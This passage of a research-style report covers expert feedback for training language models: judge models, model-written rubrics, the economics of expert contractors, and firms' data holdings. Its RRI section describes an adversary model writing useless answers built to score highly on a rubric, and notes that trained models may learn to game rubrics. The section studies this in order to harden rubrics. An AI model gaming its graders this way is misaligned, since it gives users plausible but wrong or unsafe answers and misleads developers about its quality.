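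There is even less evidence on preference tuning in logistics than in chemistry. The models in the routing studies learned costs and rules from drivers' choices, and the forecasting studies evaluated planners' changes, so neither group of studies shows how much a language model would improve from experts' comparisons of its answers. A company with a few years of forecasts, sales and planners' reasons for their corrections could test this fairly cheaply by tuning one copy of a model on all the corrections and another on only the kinds that had usually made forecasts more accurate. It could then compare how well both copies and the untuned model forecast the following year's sales.

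## How far can models stand in for experts?

Quick measurements like those in logistics are rare in medicine and law, so a developer who wants to save expert hours there has to give some of the experts' work to language models. A model can grade answers, write rubrics, get more training data from a small set of expert judgments, or choose which cases an expert should review.

### Judge models as raters

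*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement between judge models and experts in many settings, but reliability varied substantially with the task, the rubric and the model.

Judge models do very well on narrow questions. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 picked out details of other models' answers, such as the final diagnosis and whether a clinician's argument had changed it. When an experienced clinician checked its work, at least 95% of what it reported was correct, and it had found at least 96% of what it should have.

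Ranking whole answers is harder for models. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had three leading models repeat clinical specialists' comparisons of AI tools. The models generally agreed with the specialists about the best tool but ordered the others differently. On a scale where 1 means the same order and -1 the reverse, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.47, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.27 and GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers, scored -0.20. The three judges combined scored -0.07. Such judges might help a hospital choose a product, but reinforcement learning also depends on how the answers below the best one are ordered.

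### Rubrics written by models

According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 criteria in HealthBench's rubrics. Models can write rubrics much faster, but theirs tend to be worse. In *RubricBench* (2026), the judge model DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 38.8% without a rubric and 57.8% with one it had written itself. Judges scored about 26 points higher with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones, and this gap was much the same for small and leading models.

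Model-written rubrics often leave out specific facts. *FinAutoRubric* compared several ways of generating finance rubrics with rubrics that experts had written. The simpler methods covered 47% to 95% of the experts' criteria when only the topic had to match. When the expected value also had to match, the best of them covered only 32% to 46%, and a method that used expert guidance covered 41% to 81%. In the bicarbonate question, "states an initial dose" would match the topic of "recommends about 150 mEq" but not the value.

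Developers can improve these rubrics by giving the model better material or by filtering what it writes. *RubricRAG* (2026) retrieves human-written rubrics for similar questions as examples. For *ConRub-Med* (2026), three models each proposed criteria, and a fourth kept only those that all three supported. Two medical experts, who didn't know which method had produced each rubric, found the filtered rubrics more clinically relevant than a single model's. This filter can remove one model's mistakes, but it keeps any mistake that all three share and may discard a valid criterion that only one proposed.

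Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, measured what physicians' edits add. They used 7,034 medical questions, each with two answers, and trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on three kinds of rubric:

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench, hardest questions | HealthBench, all | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
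| Drafts that physicians revised | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| Built from 119 general principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 |

The drafts achieved about 90% of the physicians' gain on the hardest questions and about 60% of their gain on HealthBench as a whole. They also did best on a separate safety test. The researchers distilled the general principles from the revised rubrics and refined them with physicians. These principles worked about as well as revising each rubric by hand, and they could be reused. After Lyu and colleagues applied them to another 16,872 questions, the score on the hardest questions rose to 27.2. *Health-SCORE* (2026) similarly reports that training models with reusable rubrics worked about as well as training them with rubrics that humans wrote for each question.

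However, the drafts in *ClinAlign* also used expert feedback. Three physicians had chosen between each pair of answers, and GPT-5.1 was told which answer the majority preferred when it wrote the draft. Time may also have limited what the edits could add. The project took 632 physician hours, or about 5.4 minutes per question. If that covers everything, the three choices, the review and the independent check took about a minute each on average.

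Careful rubrics can still miss dangerous errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted single errors in otherwise unchanged medical answers and scored both versions. Doctors and other clinical reviewers examined a sample of the errors, and 80% of their reviews said the error would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Yet rubrics, including ones written by physicians, often gave both versions the same score. In one case, a hundredfold overdose made no noticeable difference to the score. Rubrics worked best when they contained the fact in question. Checking answers against retrieved medical sources caught some of the missed errors, but also flagged some of the original answers.

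### Attacking a rubric before training

*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, published in October 2026, describes a way to find weaknesses in model-written rubrics before a model trains on them. The method, RRI, needs no expert-written training questions, answers or rubrics. It works as follows:

1. A language model receives a general description of the tasks, looks up passages in public medical references, and writes a clinician's request and a rubric for it.
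2. The model then acts as an adversary. It reads the rubric and writes an answer that should score as high as possible while being as useless as possible.
3. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric.
4. A judge model scores both. The rubric passes if the honest answer leads by at least 0.20, where full marks are 1.
5. If the rubric fails, the model rewrites the request and the rubric, and the adversary attacks again. The new version replaces the old one only if the useless answer's lead shrinks. There are at most two rounds.
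6. The model in training answers the request and learns from its rubric scores, as in other rubric training.

Repairs continue during training. The model proposes new criteria. If a criterion awards points, the judge keeps it only when the honest answer meets it and the bad one doesn't. If it deducts points, the reverse must be true. Another model studies the successful attacks and changes the instructions for writing future tasks.

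One generated request is about weighing the risk of stroke against the risk of bleeding in an 82-year-old who has an irregular heartbeat and keeps falling. An answer could do well on the original rubric by naming the standard stroke-risk score, even if it gave the patient one point for age instead of two, or recommended a reduced dose of a blood thinner without the weight and kidney results needed to justify it. After new criteria were added for the scoring and the reason for the dose, the average reward for answers to this request fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

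Nearly 99% of the model-written rubrics failed the adversary's test. In one run, repairing them cut the useless answer's average lead from 0.43 to 0.01, but the honest answer reached the required margin on only 22% of the repaired tasks. Most of the repaired rubrics therefore still had a known weakness when they were used in training. The researchers kept them because they were better than the originals and made the training tasks more varied.

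The researchers compared RRI with a version that used fixed instructions and skipped the attacks and repairs. Both versions trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on tasks written from a description of HealthBench Professional:

| Test | Untrained score | Gain without repair | Gain with RRI | RRI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 0.374 | 1.8 points | 14.2 points | 0.516 |
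| HealthBench Hard | 0.143 | 4.5 points | 10.3 points | 0.246 |
| PRBench Hard (finance and law) | 0.189 | 1.2 points | 6.6 points | 0.255 |
| ProfBench (science and business) | 0.345 | 4.7 points | 8.0 points | 0.425 |

On the last two tests, which are outside medicine, RRI's gains were 7.4 points (a point is 0.01) in finance, 5.6 in law, 11.0 in consulting and 13.2 in chemistry. This is good evidence for the transfer view, since no lawyer, banker or chemist gave feedback during training.

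The chemistry figure is uncertain because it comes from only ten tasks. One report that improved from zero to full marks would raise the average by ten points. The finance and law test has 550 tasks.

It is also unclear how much of the gain outside medicine came from attacking the rubrics, because the comparison version lacked both the repairs and the changing instructions. The researchers separated the two only in medicine, with a 9-billion-parameter model. The score was 0.424 with fixed instructions, 0.506 with changing instructions but no adversary, and 0.533 with the full method, so the adversary accounted for about a quarter of the improvement.

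The model may have learned to state specific facts and justify them, which is useful in any profession. It may also have learned to write answers that score well on rubrics. The four tests can't fully separate these explanations because they all use expert-written rubrics applied by the same judge model. A blind comparison by lawyers and chemists would help distinguish them.

Another result suggests that medical training wasn't a great disadvantage. The smaller model gained 4.8 points on PRBench Hard after training on tasks written for finance and law, less than the larger model gained from medical tasks. The two models differed in size and in the tools they used during training, so the comparison isn't a fair test of field-specific training.

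### Reward models from a few thousand pairs

A developer can also collect a small set of preferences and have a model produce more training data from them. *GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) used 3,000 pairs of answers from the online health service iCliniq. For each pair, a model wrote several judgments with reasons, without being shown which answer the dataset preferred. Judgments that matched the dataset's preference became good examples, and the rest became bad ones. Each good judgment was paired with each bad one, so two good and three bad judgments would turn one original pair into six training pairs.

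Training gives more weight to pairs of judgments that the model wrote confidently:

weight = log(1 + exp(α × difference in level))

A confident judgment has level 2 if it is correct and -2 if it is wrong, while a hesitant one has level 1 or -1. If α is 1, a pair of confident judgments has a weight of about 4.0 and a pair of hesitant ones about 2.1, so a confident mistake affects training more than a hesitant one.

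The resulting judge picked the preferred answer in 83% of 500 other pairs. A standard reward model trained on the same 3,000 pairs scored 68%, and GPT-4o scored 81% without this training. The judge's lead over GPT-4o is ten pairs, which could easily be chance, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *GEM*, did without a separate reward model. Their model wrote up to five reasoned answers to each question and scored its own reasoning:

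score = -(uncertainty about the final answer) + λ × (average uncertainty at the most uncertain steps)

The idea is that good reasoning considers alternatives and then reaches a firm conclusion. Suppose λ is 0.5 and two answers both have an uncertainty of 1.5 at their hardest steps. If the final uncertainty is 0.1 in one and 0.9 in the other, they score 0.65 and -0.15. But the formula contains no medical facts, so a confident wrong dose can score 0.65 too. The tuned model agreed with the preferred medical answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.5% and 70.1% for two standard methods. (The paper's text and table disagree about which method got which of the two lower scores.)

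Neither study shows that a few thousand expert judgments are enough, because it is unclear how many of the judgments came from experts. *GFRIEND* doesn't explain who chose the accepted answers. *GEM* reports "expert agreement", but it obtained its labels "via experts or heuristic signals" and doesn't report how many came from each. If a simple rule produced many of the labels, the models may have learned that rule. If experts judged all 3,000 pairs, the work would have taken 96 hours at the lawyers' pace of 1.92 minutes per pair.

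### Sending only doubtful cases to experts

Experts can also leave the easy cases to a judge model if something identifies the hard ones. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used a fast judge that returns only probabilities. They accepted its confident verdicts and sent the rest to GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs, this was 0.9 points more accurate than using GPT-6 for every pair, and it cost 41% as much. The method was weaker on prose without a reference answer, a category that includes much medical and legal advice.

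A judge that can't detect its own mistakes saves much less work. In one test in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a small judge had to send 80% of the cases to a stronger judge for their combined accuracy to come within a point of the stronger judge's. In another, the pair was still five points less accurate than the stronger judge alone after the small judge sent on 67%. Both studies sent the doubtful cases to a stronger model rather than an expert, so neither shows how many expert hours such a system would save.

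Disagreement between models is also useful for deciding which cases need an expert. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) used it to choose cases for experts who were revising instructions for labelling text. A few hours of their work produced better instructions than an earlier process that had taken months. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes a similar process for correcting a medical benchmark. One model checks the answer key for unsound answers, and a second system works out new answers without access to the old ones. Physicians then review the cases where the old and new answers differ most.

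If every model makes the same mistake, none of these signals will send the case to an expert. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) therefore adds a random sample to the uncertain cases that experts review. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that such a sample can also correct an overall result. Suppose a judge model labels 80% of 10,000 answers safe. In a random sample of 200, it labels 79% safe, but experts find that only 70% are. Subtracting the nine-point difference from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 71%. This corrects the average but doesn't identify the unsafe answers outside the sample, so it helps more with testing than with training.

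### Can a model check its own mistakes?

One objection to these methods is that they are circular. Suppose one model writes the rubric, labels the training answers and grades the final test, and it has learned a dose limit that is too high. The rubric will contain the wrong limit, training will reward answers that follow it, and the final score will rise. Repeated checks can catch occasional slips, but not an error that the model makes in every role.

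Judge models also favour answers like their own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge in one medical test ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of this bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias remains even when a program can check every criterion, and that using several judges only reduces it.

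Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, showed how a judge's errors can spread. In 814 training runs, they taught small models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". One judge, set to accept only answers it rated as almost certainly correct, rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, a Llama model said "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the former capitals it could name before, although none of those questions had been in the training data. When the researchers blocked "I don't know", the model still answered 94% of the refused questions correctly.

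The problem didn't show up in the model's overall accuracy or refusal rate. Taking a majority vote of five judges didn't prevent it, because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers. A medical judge that was too strict about drugs in pregnancy might similarly teach a model to avoid the whole subject. But Yue and Vance didn't establish whether this happens with long answers.

A judge model with references or search tools may know more than the model it trains, and the same experiments show that this can help. When the judge saw the correct answer, or was a much stronger model, the trained models kept answering the questions about former capitals. But little of the judge's extra knowledge carried over to new questions. Training with the judge corrected only about one more answer in a hundred than training a model on the majority vote of its own earlier answers.

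*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) also found that the information given to a judge mattered more than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. Reference answers helped on questions with a single answer. For news summaries, however, adding a correct reference summary undid most of the benefit of showing the judge the original article.

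A judge may also ignore the reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often failed to follow one that contradicted what they had learned in training. The researchers created these conflicts by swapping the reference answers, so what the judges had learned was often right. In practice, the same tendency could lead a judge to mark an answer wrong for following a recently updated treatment guideline.

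RRI provides evidence both for and against using models in place of experts. In one version, the same 9-billion-parameter model wrote the tasks, attacked and repaired the rubrics, and graded the answers. It scored 10.3 points higher on HealthBench Professional than without the repairs, and the lead was 12.3 points when GPT-5.4 regraded the same answers. Physicians had written that test's rubrics, so the improvement wasn't just the model approving its own work. Without retrieved references, the lead fell to 4.0 points, though the trained model had also lost its search tools.

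However, the loop left some errors uncorrected. The researchers collected 12,147 cases in which the answer with the highest rubric score lost a comparison made without the rubric. In a third of them, that answer contained wrong or unsafe content that no criterion penalised. In another 14%, the rubric itself was wrong, outdated or too narrow. For tasks modelled on ProfBench, that share was 32%, rising from 28% in the first half of training to 35% in the second. In one legal task, both answers relied on the same invented statute. Another language model sorted these cases, so the figures may leave out errors that it couldn't recognise.

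### The expert work that remains

Each of these methods still uses expert knowledge, some of it from work that experts had already done:

| Method | Expert input in training | Expert input in checking |
|---|---|---|
| *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* | Published medical references | Expert-written tests in medicine and other fields |
| Lyu and colleagues | Choices between answers, edited rubrics and general principles | HealthBench's physician-written rubrics |
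| *ConRub-Med* | No expert review of every rubric | A blind review by two medical experts |
| *GFRIEND* and *GEM* | An unknown share of 3,000 labels | An unknown share of 500 labels |
| Sending doubtful cases to experts | Verdicts on those cases | Verdicts on a random sample |

Thomson Reuters, which checks its judge models against expert labels, also takes the judges' starting criteria from those labels, as Chen and colleagues explain.

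Final tests are the hardest part to hand over to a model because they are supposed to reveal errors that training missed. Experts also have to keep writing new tests. RRI's training tasks imitated the form of HealthBench Professional, and its gain on that test was larger than on any of the three tests the tasks didn't imitate. A developer who reports only results on the imitated test will probably overstate the model's improvement.

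## What does expert feedback cost, and who supplies it?

Even a developer that uses judge models for most grading has to pay experts for test questions, rubrics and decisions on doubtful cases. Large developers buy much of this work from data companies, which recruit professionals as contractors. Some developers also run their own networks of experts.

### From the developer to the expert

The main data companies include Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI, Handshake AI and micro1. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, reposted as *你可能會是下個目標* (Dzieza, 2026). A typical order starts when a developer finds that its model is weak in, say, chemistry, and pays a data company to find chemists. The company screens applicants, often with an AI interviewer. Some recruits write questions that the model gets wrong. Others write ideal answers, rubrics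 or step-by-step accounts of their reasoning, and other workers check the results. The data company delivers a batch, and work stops while the developer tests how the data affect the model. The developer may then order more, ask only for organic chemists, switch to another supplier or move on to biology.

Orders for office work can be more elaborate. Mercor has asked teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants to play the staff of an invented company, such as a mining firm considering building data centres, and to write a hundred or more documents for it. A second team uses the documents to create tasks that a model fails, then writes the rubrics and ideal answers.

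Contractors usually know the developer only as "the client", and their contracts forbid them to name it if they find out who it is. This secrecy may make their feedback worse. A pharmacist who doesn't know whether patients or doctors will read a reply can't easily judge how much the reply should explain.

The same data company often works for several rival developers. Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% came from companies that make large general models, and its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sharing a supplier has risks, and Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor lost another large customer, Meta, because of a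 security breach.

### OpenAI's physicians

OpenAI buys expert feedback from Mercor but also has its own network of more than 260 physicians. In January, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported that these physicians had given feedback on the company's models more than 600,000 times over two years. By 18 June, the company was reporting more than 700,000 reviewed responses.

If both figures count the same thing, the physicians added roughly 100,000 reviews in 162 days. That is about 620 a day, or one every two or three minutes around the clock, which fits OpenAI's remark in June that a physician reviews a new response "every few minutes". At five to ten minutes per review, each physician would spend about one and a half to three hours a week on the work, which a doctor who still sees patients could manage.

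A lasting network also lets the developer ask the same physicians to judge a reply again weeks later, which is hard with contractors who left when their project ended.

But OpenAI's 260 physicians cover 26 specialties and 49 languages, which make 1,274 combinations. Unless most of the physicians have several specialties and languages, many combinations have no physician. A question in Vietnamese about a rare blood disorder may go to someone who knows the language or the disease, but not both.

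### What the advertisements offer

A job board for this kind of work publishes daily figures in AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. They come from the data companies' own listings, and on 4 December 2026 nearly 4,000 open roles stated an hourly rate. The board calculates the median rate that each platform advertised in the previous four weeks:

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Platforms compared |
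|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

The pay gap between platforms is partly due to their hiring in different countries, but it remains wide among roles open to people living in the United States. For law, medicine and finance combined, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24. In the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one.

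The jobs within a category also differ. "Medicine and nursing" can cover both a surgeon who writes rubrics and a nurse who checks transcripts, so two platforms might not offer the same person such different pay. Still, a budget based on one platform's rate could be wrong by a factor of five or more.

Some advertised rates are higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports offers of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. The attorneys' rate is nearly three times the highest platform median for law, so it is a poor guide to what lawyers are usually paid. Advisor Perspectives' February column *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) has an even higher figure in its headline.

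Ordinary rates are much lower. Mercor's guide for job seekers, *AI Trainer Salary*, gives an average of about $31 an hour in early 2026, with rates ranging from $12 to more than $200. That average includes people who do simple labelling.

### What contractors earn

Contractors' earnings depend on their hours as well as their hourly rate, and the hours are unpredictable. Fortune (2026) reports that some of Mercor's contractors work ten hours a week and others 40 or more. In an essay in askhoma's *I Work in Hollywood*, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler says she read an online comment that Mercor was paying writers $150 an hour and that it was "easy money", but she found that it wasn't. If a project at that rate promises 20 hours a week for eight weeks but ends after two, the contractor earns $6,000 instead of $24,000.

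Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Across the company, that averages roughly $930 per contractor per week, or a little over nine hours' pay at $100 an hour.

The 30,000 figure is uncertain, however, because sources define it differently. The New York Times says Mercor pays that many contractors every day, Dzieza says that many work on its platform each week, and Fortune says it hired that many in 2025. If more than 30,000 people share the $4 million, the average is lower.

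Earnings also vary widely around the average. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week. Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month and a linguist who had found no work for five months.

Unpaid time lowers actual hourly pay further. Some of Mercor's contractors told Dzieza that they switched off the time-tracking software and kept working to meet targets. Someone who spends five hours on a task but records three and a half at $50 an hour earns $175, or $35 an hour. Because of this unrecorded work, estimates based on recorded hours will understate how long expert feedback takes.

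### What the developer pays

Developers pay more than contractors receive because suppliers such as Mercor keep a share. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, puts contractors' pay at about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue. At that ratio, a developer would pay about $225 an hour for a contractor who receives $150. An earlier newsletter by selinasstack, *Mercor*, estimated that the company keeps about 35% of what its clients pay, which would make the price about $231.

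These estimates are consistent with Mercor's reported payments to contractors. Its revenue was running at $2 billion a year in June 2026, according to 茄子. Two-thirds of that is about $3.7 million a day, close to the $4 million a day that the New York Times reported in August it paid contractors.

Mercor's share may grow. Its gross margin, the part of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company expects 56% by 2030. It attributes the expected rise to its growth and changes in what it sells, so it isn't necessarily planning to cut pay.

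### A budget for 700,000 reviews

OpenAI's announcements don't give its physicians' pay or the length of a review, so the cost can only be roughly estimated. If each review takes five to ten minutes, 700,000 reviews take about 58,000 to 117,000 hours. At $150 an hour, that comes to $8.8 million to $17.5 million over nearly two and a half years.

Other assumptions change the result considerably:

| Assumption | 5 minutes per review | 10 minutes per review |
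|---|---|---|
| $150 an hour, one physician per response | $8.8 million | $17.5 million |
| $37 an hour (lowest platform median in medicine) | $2.2 million | $4.3 million |
| $180 an hour (highest platform median in medicine) | $10.5 million | $21.0 million |
| $150 for the physician, through a data company that charges $225 | $13.1 million | $26.3 million |
| $150, with a second physician, and a third if they disagree | $19.5 million | $38.9 million |
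| $150, with three physicians for every response | $26.3 million | $52.5 million |

The fifth row uses HealthBench's disagreement rate of 22.5%, which applies to single criteria. Third opinions on whole replies would cost more. A developer can keep the total down by paying for extra opinions mainly on test questions.

The real cost could be lower than the figure in the first row. Physicians in many of OpenAI's 60 countries earn much less than American ones, and the 700,000 may already include second opinions on the same response. But the budget leaves out the cost of writing rubrics, training the reviewers and paying the staff who run the network.

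The cost of expert feedback depends as much on its form as on the hourly rate. At $150 an hour, a lawyer who compares two answers at the median pace in *JudgmentBench* costs $4.80 per comparison, and one who scores an answer against an existing rubric costs about $12. Building one of the spreadsheets in *FrontierFinance* from scratch would cost about $2,700. The judge model in *Autorubric* graded roughly 12,800 answers for the price of one rubric score from the lawyer. Because the model is so much cheaper, a developer will use an expert only where the expert's judgment is likely to be better.

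### Small sums for the largest developers

Developers of large general models paid Mercor about $559 million in the first half of 2026, or roughly $3.1 million a day. The basic budget for all 700,000 physician reviews equals about three to six days of those payments, or at most 17 days if three physicians review every response. Price alone is unlikely to stop one of these developers from collecting expert feedback in medicine or several dozen other fields.

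A hospital group or a small start-up would find $10 million a lot to spend, but useful projects can cost far less. Physicians spent 632 hours on the rubrics in *ClinAlign*, which would cost about $95,000 at $150 an hour.

Total spending is harder to establish. Online Journalism Awards' *The Invisible Labor of AI*, a page with The Verge's prize entry, mentions "an estimated cost of $10 billion a year" for the data and workers that Mercor supplies to OpenAI, Anthropic and similar companies. That is about eight times Mercor's annualized revenue in early 2026, so it can't be Mercor's income alone and may be an estimate for the whole industry. Dzieza's article makes the vaguer but safer claim that AI companies have together paid professionals billions of dollars to write criteria for good work.

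Not all of Mercor's revenue comes from expert feedback either. For one project, it paid about 5,000 people $21 an hour to tag Instagram videos. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, the science writer John Horgan (2026) recounts that the company invited him in November 2026 to join a network of generalists who write prompts and grade general reasoning. So developers still buy general feedback on a large scale, and we can't tell from their spending how much of the improvement in their models comes from specialists.

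### People, willingness or hours?

Data companies have no general shortage of applicants, contrary to the view that experts are scarce. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), claims in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company's network has more than five million experts. If 30,000 of them work in a given week, that is 0.6% of the network. One contractor told Dzieza that she had applied for dozens of projects and got three.

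Such totals are partly advertising. Scale AI's figure of more than 700,000 includes anyone with a college degree. Even a network of five million might contain very few haematologists who speak Vietnamese. PYMNTS reports that experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, but the label "expert" doesn't show whether someone has practised recently.

Many recruits are available because they can't find better work. Handshake, a careers site for students and graduates, reported in August 2025 that job postings had fallen by more than 16% in a year while applications per posting had risen by 26%. It also started a business that places job seekers in AI training work. Futurism describes a woman with an Ivy League PhD who was on food stamps when she applied for a Mercor project paying $55 an hour. The same article cites a study in which about 86% of data workers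 had struggled to pay their bills. The study covers data workers in general, so the share is probably lower among doctors and lawyers.

Quality is a problem in fields that change quickly, because the experts who know most about current cases are in full practice and have less time to offer than people without a job. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, a news summary from November 2025, notes that some contractors keep their regular jobs and do this work on the side. A developer who wants practising experts may therefore do better to hire many of them for two or three hours a week than a few for 40.

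Many contractors dislike what the work is for, but their reluctance is a smaller obstacle than one might expect. A documentary maker who had won Emmys told a colleague, "I'm being handed a shovel and told to dig my own grave." Horgan, who calls himself an AI hater, described Mercor's invitation as a moral dilemma. People with such doubts often accept because they need the money or because the pay is very good. One contractor told Advisor Perspectives that they would never earn as much again.

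High pay can attract a lawyer who has other options, but not one who has no spare time. So in common professions, developers mostly lack hours from people in active practice. In narrow specialties and less widely spoken languages, there may be too few experts.

Demand for experts in a field can also run out. The linguist who was out of work had earned a steady income by writing rubrics for questions the models failed to answer. Late in 2025, the models began to find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about. His output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at most. Everyone else on the project had the same trouble, and the project ended. When he looked for more work, he found requests for medical experts, human resources managers and teachers.

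This partly supports the transfer view, since the models seem to have needed little more from linguists. But the developer had already paid for a year of linguists' work, and one case is not enough to tell whether the models would have improved without it. Developers have also moved on to other professions, which suggests they still expect separate feedback from each to be worth buying, at least for a time.

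### Cancelled projects and pay cuts

Because developers order data in batches, contractors' work starts and stops without warning. A former content marketer whom Dzieza calls Katya had worked on a project for two days when Mercor paused it. The company cancelled it a few days later. In an extract published by Longreads, Fowler writes that four platforms hired and fired her on seven projects between February and April 2026. Mercor replied that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible.

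The largest dispute was over the project to tag Instagram videos. Contractors had expected it to last until December 2025, according to VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, which follows reporting by Forbes. In early November, Mercor ended the project and removed thousands of people from its chat system. It then invited them to do the same work for $16 an hour, 24% less than before. The new rate was below California's minimum wage, but some people there carried on because they needed the money.

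That project required no professional training, but nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed reported that demands rose, deadlines tightened and pay fell as a project went on. Katya's third project paid $8 an hour less than an almost identical earlier one, and it also required her to find questions the model would get wrong. One cause is that the developer changes its instructions. If the new instructions make each task take longer, the data company's original price is too low, and it either cuts pay or tells people to work faster.

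Contractors have little bargaining power because confidentiality agreements prevent them from describing their experience to another employer. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry for about a decade, told Dzieza that this secrecy gives AI developers their "pricing power".

Data companies treat these workers as independent contractors, who get no paid leave, overtime or unemployment benefits. In three class actions filed against Mercor in the six months before Dzieza's article, the plaintiffs argue that the company controls workers so closely that they are employees. Surge AI and Scale AI have faced similar suits, and Scale AI was settling. Mercor's spokesperson replied that project work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. If the courts side with the workers, the price of feedback will probably rise,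 because someone will have to pay for the benefits.

### Checking who did the work

Mercor requires contractors to install software called Insightful, which monitors what they do on their computers and prompts them to say whether they are working if they stop typing for a few minutes. Mercor can deduct time that the software classes as unproductive. Data companies argue that they need this monitoring to record hours accurately and to catch anyone using AI.

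Monitoring software may measure the wrong thing when the work is expert feedback. A doctor who stops typing to think about whether a dose is safe looks less productive than one who clicks quickly through a stack of replies. Time pressure can also cause the cheating that the software is supposed to prevent. A retail expert whose target fell from eight hours per task to three and a half switched off Insightful and asked two chatbots for questions that would defeat a model. She then asked another chatbot to make the text sound more human.

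Employees of data companies told Dzieza that they constantly struggle to keep out AI-written work. Developers have improved models with rubrics that other models wrote, so Dzieza's claim that models gradually get worse when they train on AI-written text is too strong as a general rule. The more certain harm is that the developer pays $150 an hour for something it could have produced for a fraction of a cent. The developer may also mistake a model's opinion for an independent check, and so believe that a physician has approved an error that several models share.

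False credentials are a separate problem. A data company can look up a doctor's licence in a public register, but not every profession has such a register. Even a valid licence doesn't prove that its owner is the person doing the work. Mercor interviews candidates on camera and checks their backgrounds before hiring them, but neither step tests whether they can find a mistake in a model's answer.

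A developer can test this directly by planting known errors among the replies. Suppose that a competent physician notices 80% of them and an impostor notices 40%. If reviewers must find at least 12 of 20 planted errors to pass, 99% of the physicians and about 6% of the impostors will pass. At seven and a half minutes each, the 20 tests cost $375 per reviewer, or less than $100,000 for a network of 260.

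But this test won't catch a reviewer who secretly uses a chatbot. GPT-5 flagged far more errors than a typical human rater in Cecil and Freedman's study, so a reviewer who cheats could score much higher than an honest one. The planted errors should include some that current models miss, and the developer will have to keep finding new ones as models improve.

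## What feedback do established firms hold, and does it give them an edge?

A legal publisher or a drug company can check who its experts are more easily than a data company can, because it already employs them and knows their work. It also owns many years of those experts' work, and its software may record what customers do with a model's answers. On the scarcity view, these resources should let such firms build better models in their fields than a general developer can.

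### Content, staff and usage records

The three kinds of holding look different in each field:

| Field | Content | Expert staff | Usage records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Summaries of court rulings, practice guides | Lawyers who write and edit them | A lawyer's edits to a drafted clause |
| Medicine | Clinical reference articles | Physicians who keep them up to date | A doctor's changes to a drafted letter |
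| Chemistry | Reaction databases, laboratory notebooks | Medicinal chemists | The proposed compounds that chemists chose to make |
| Logistics | Delivery and sales histories | Route and demand planners | A driver's departures from the planned route |

Of these, only the usage records are already expert feedback in the strict sense. A lawyer who changes a clause that a model drafted, for example, is judging the model's answer. Content exists before the model answers anything, so it becomes feedback only when somebody turns it into reference answers or rubrics. Staff can give any kind of feedback, but the firm must pay for their time, just as a developer pays contractors.

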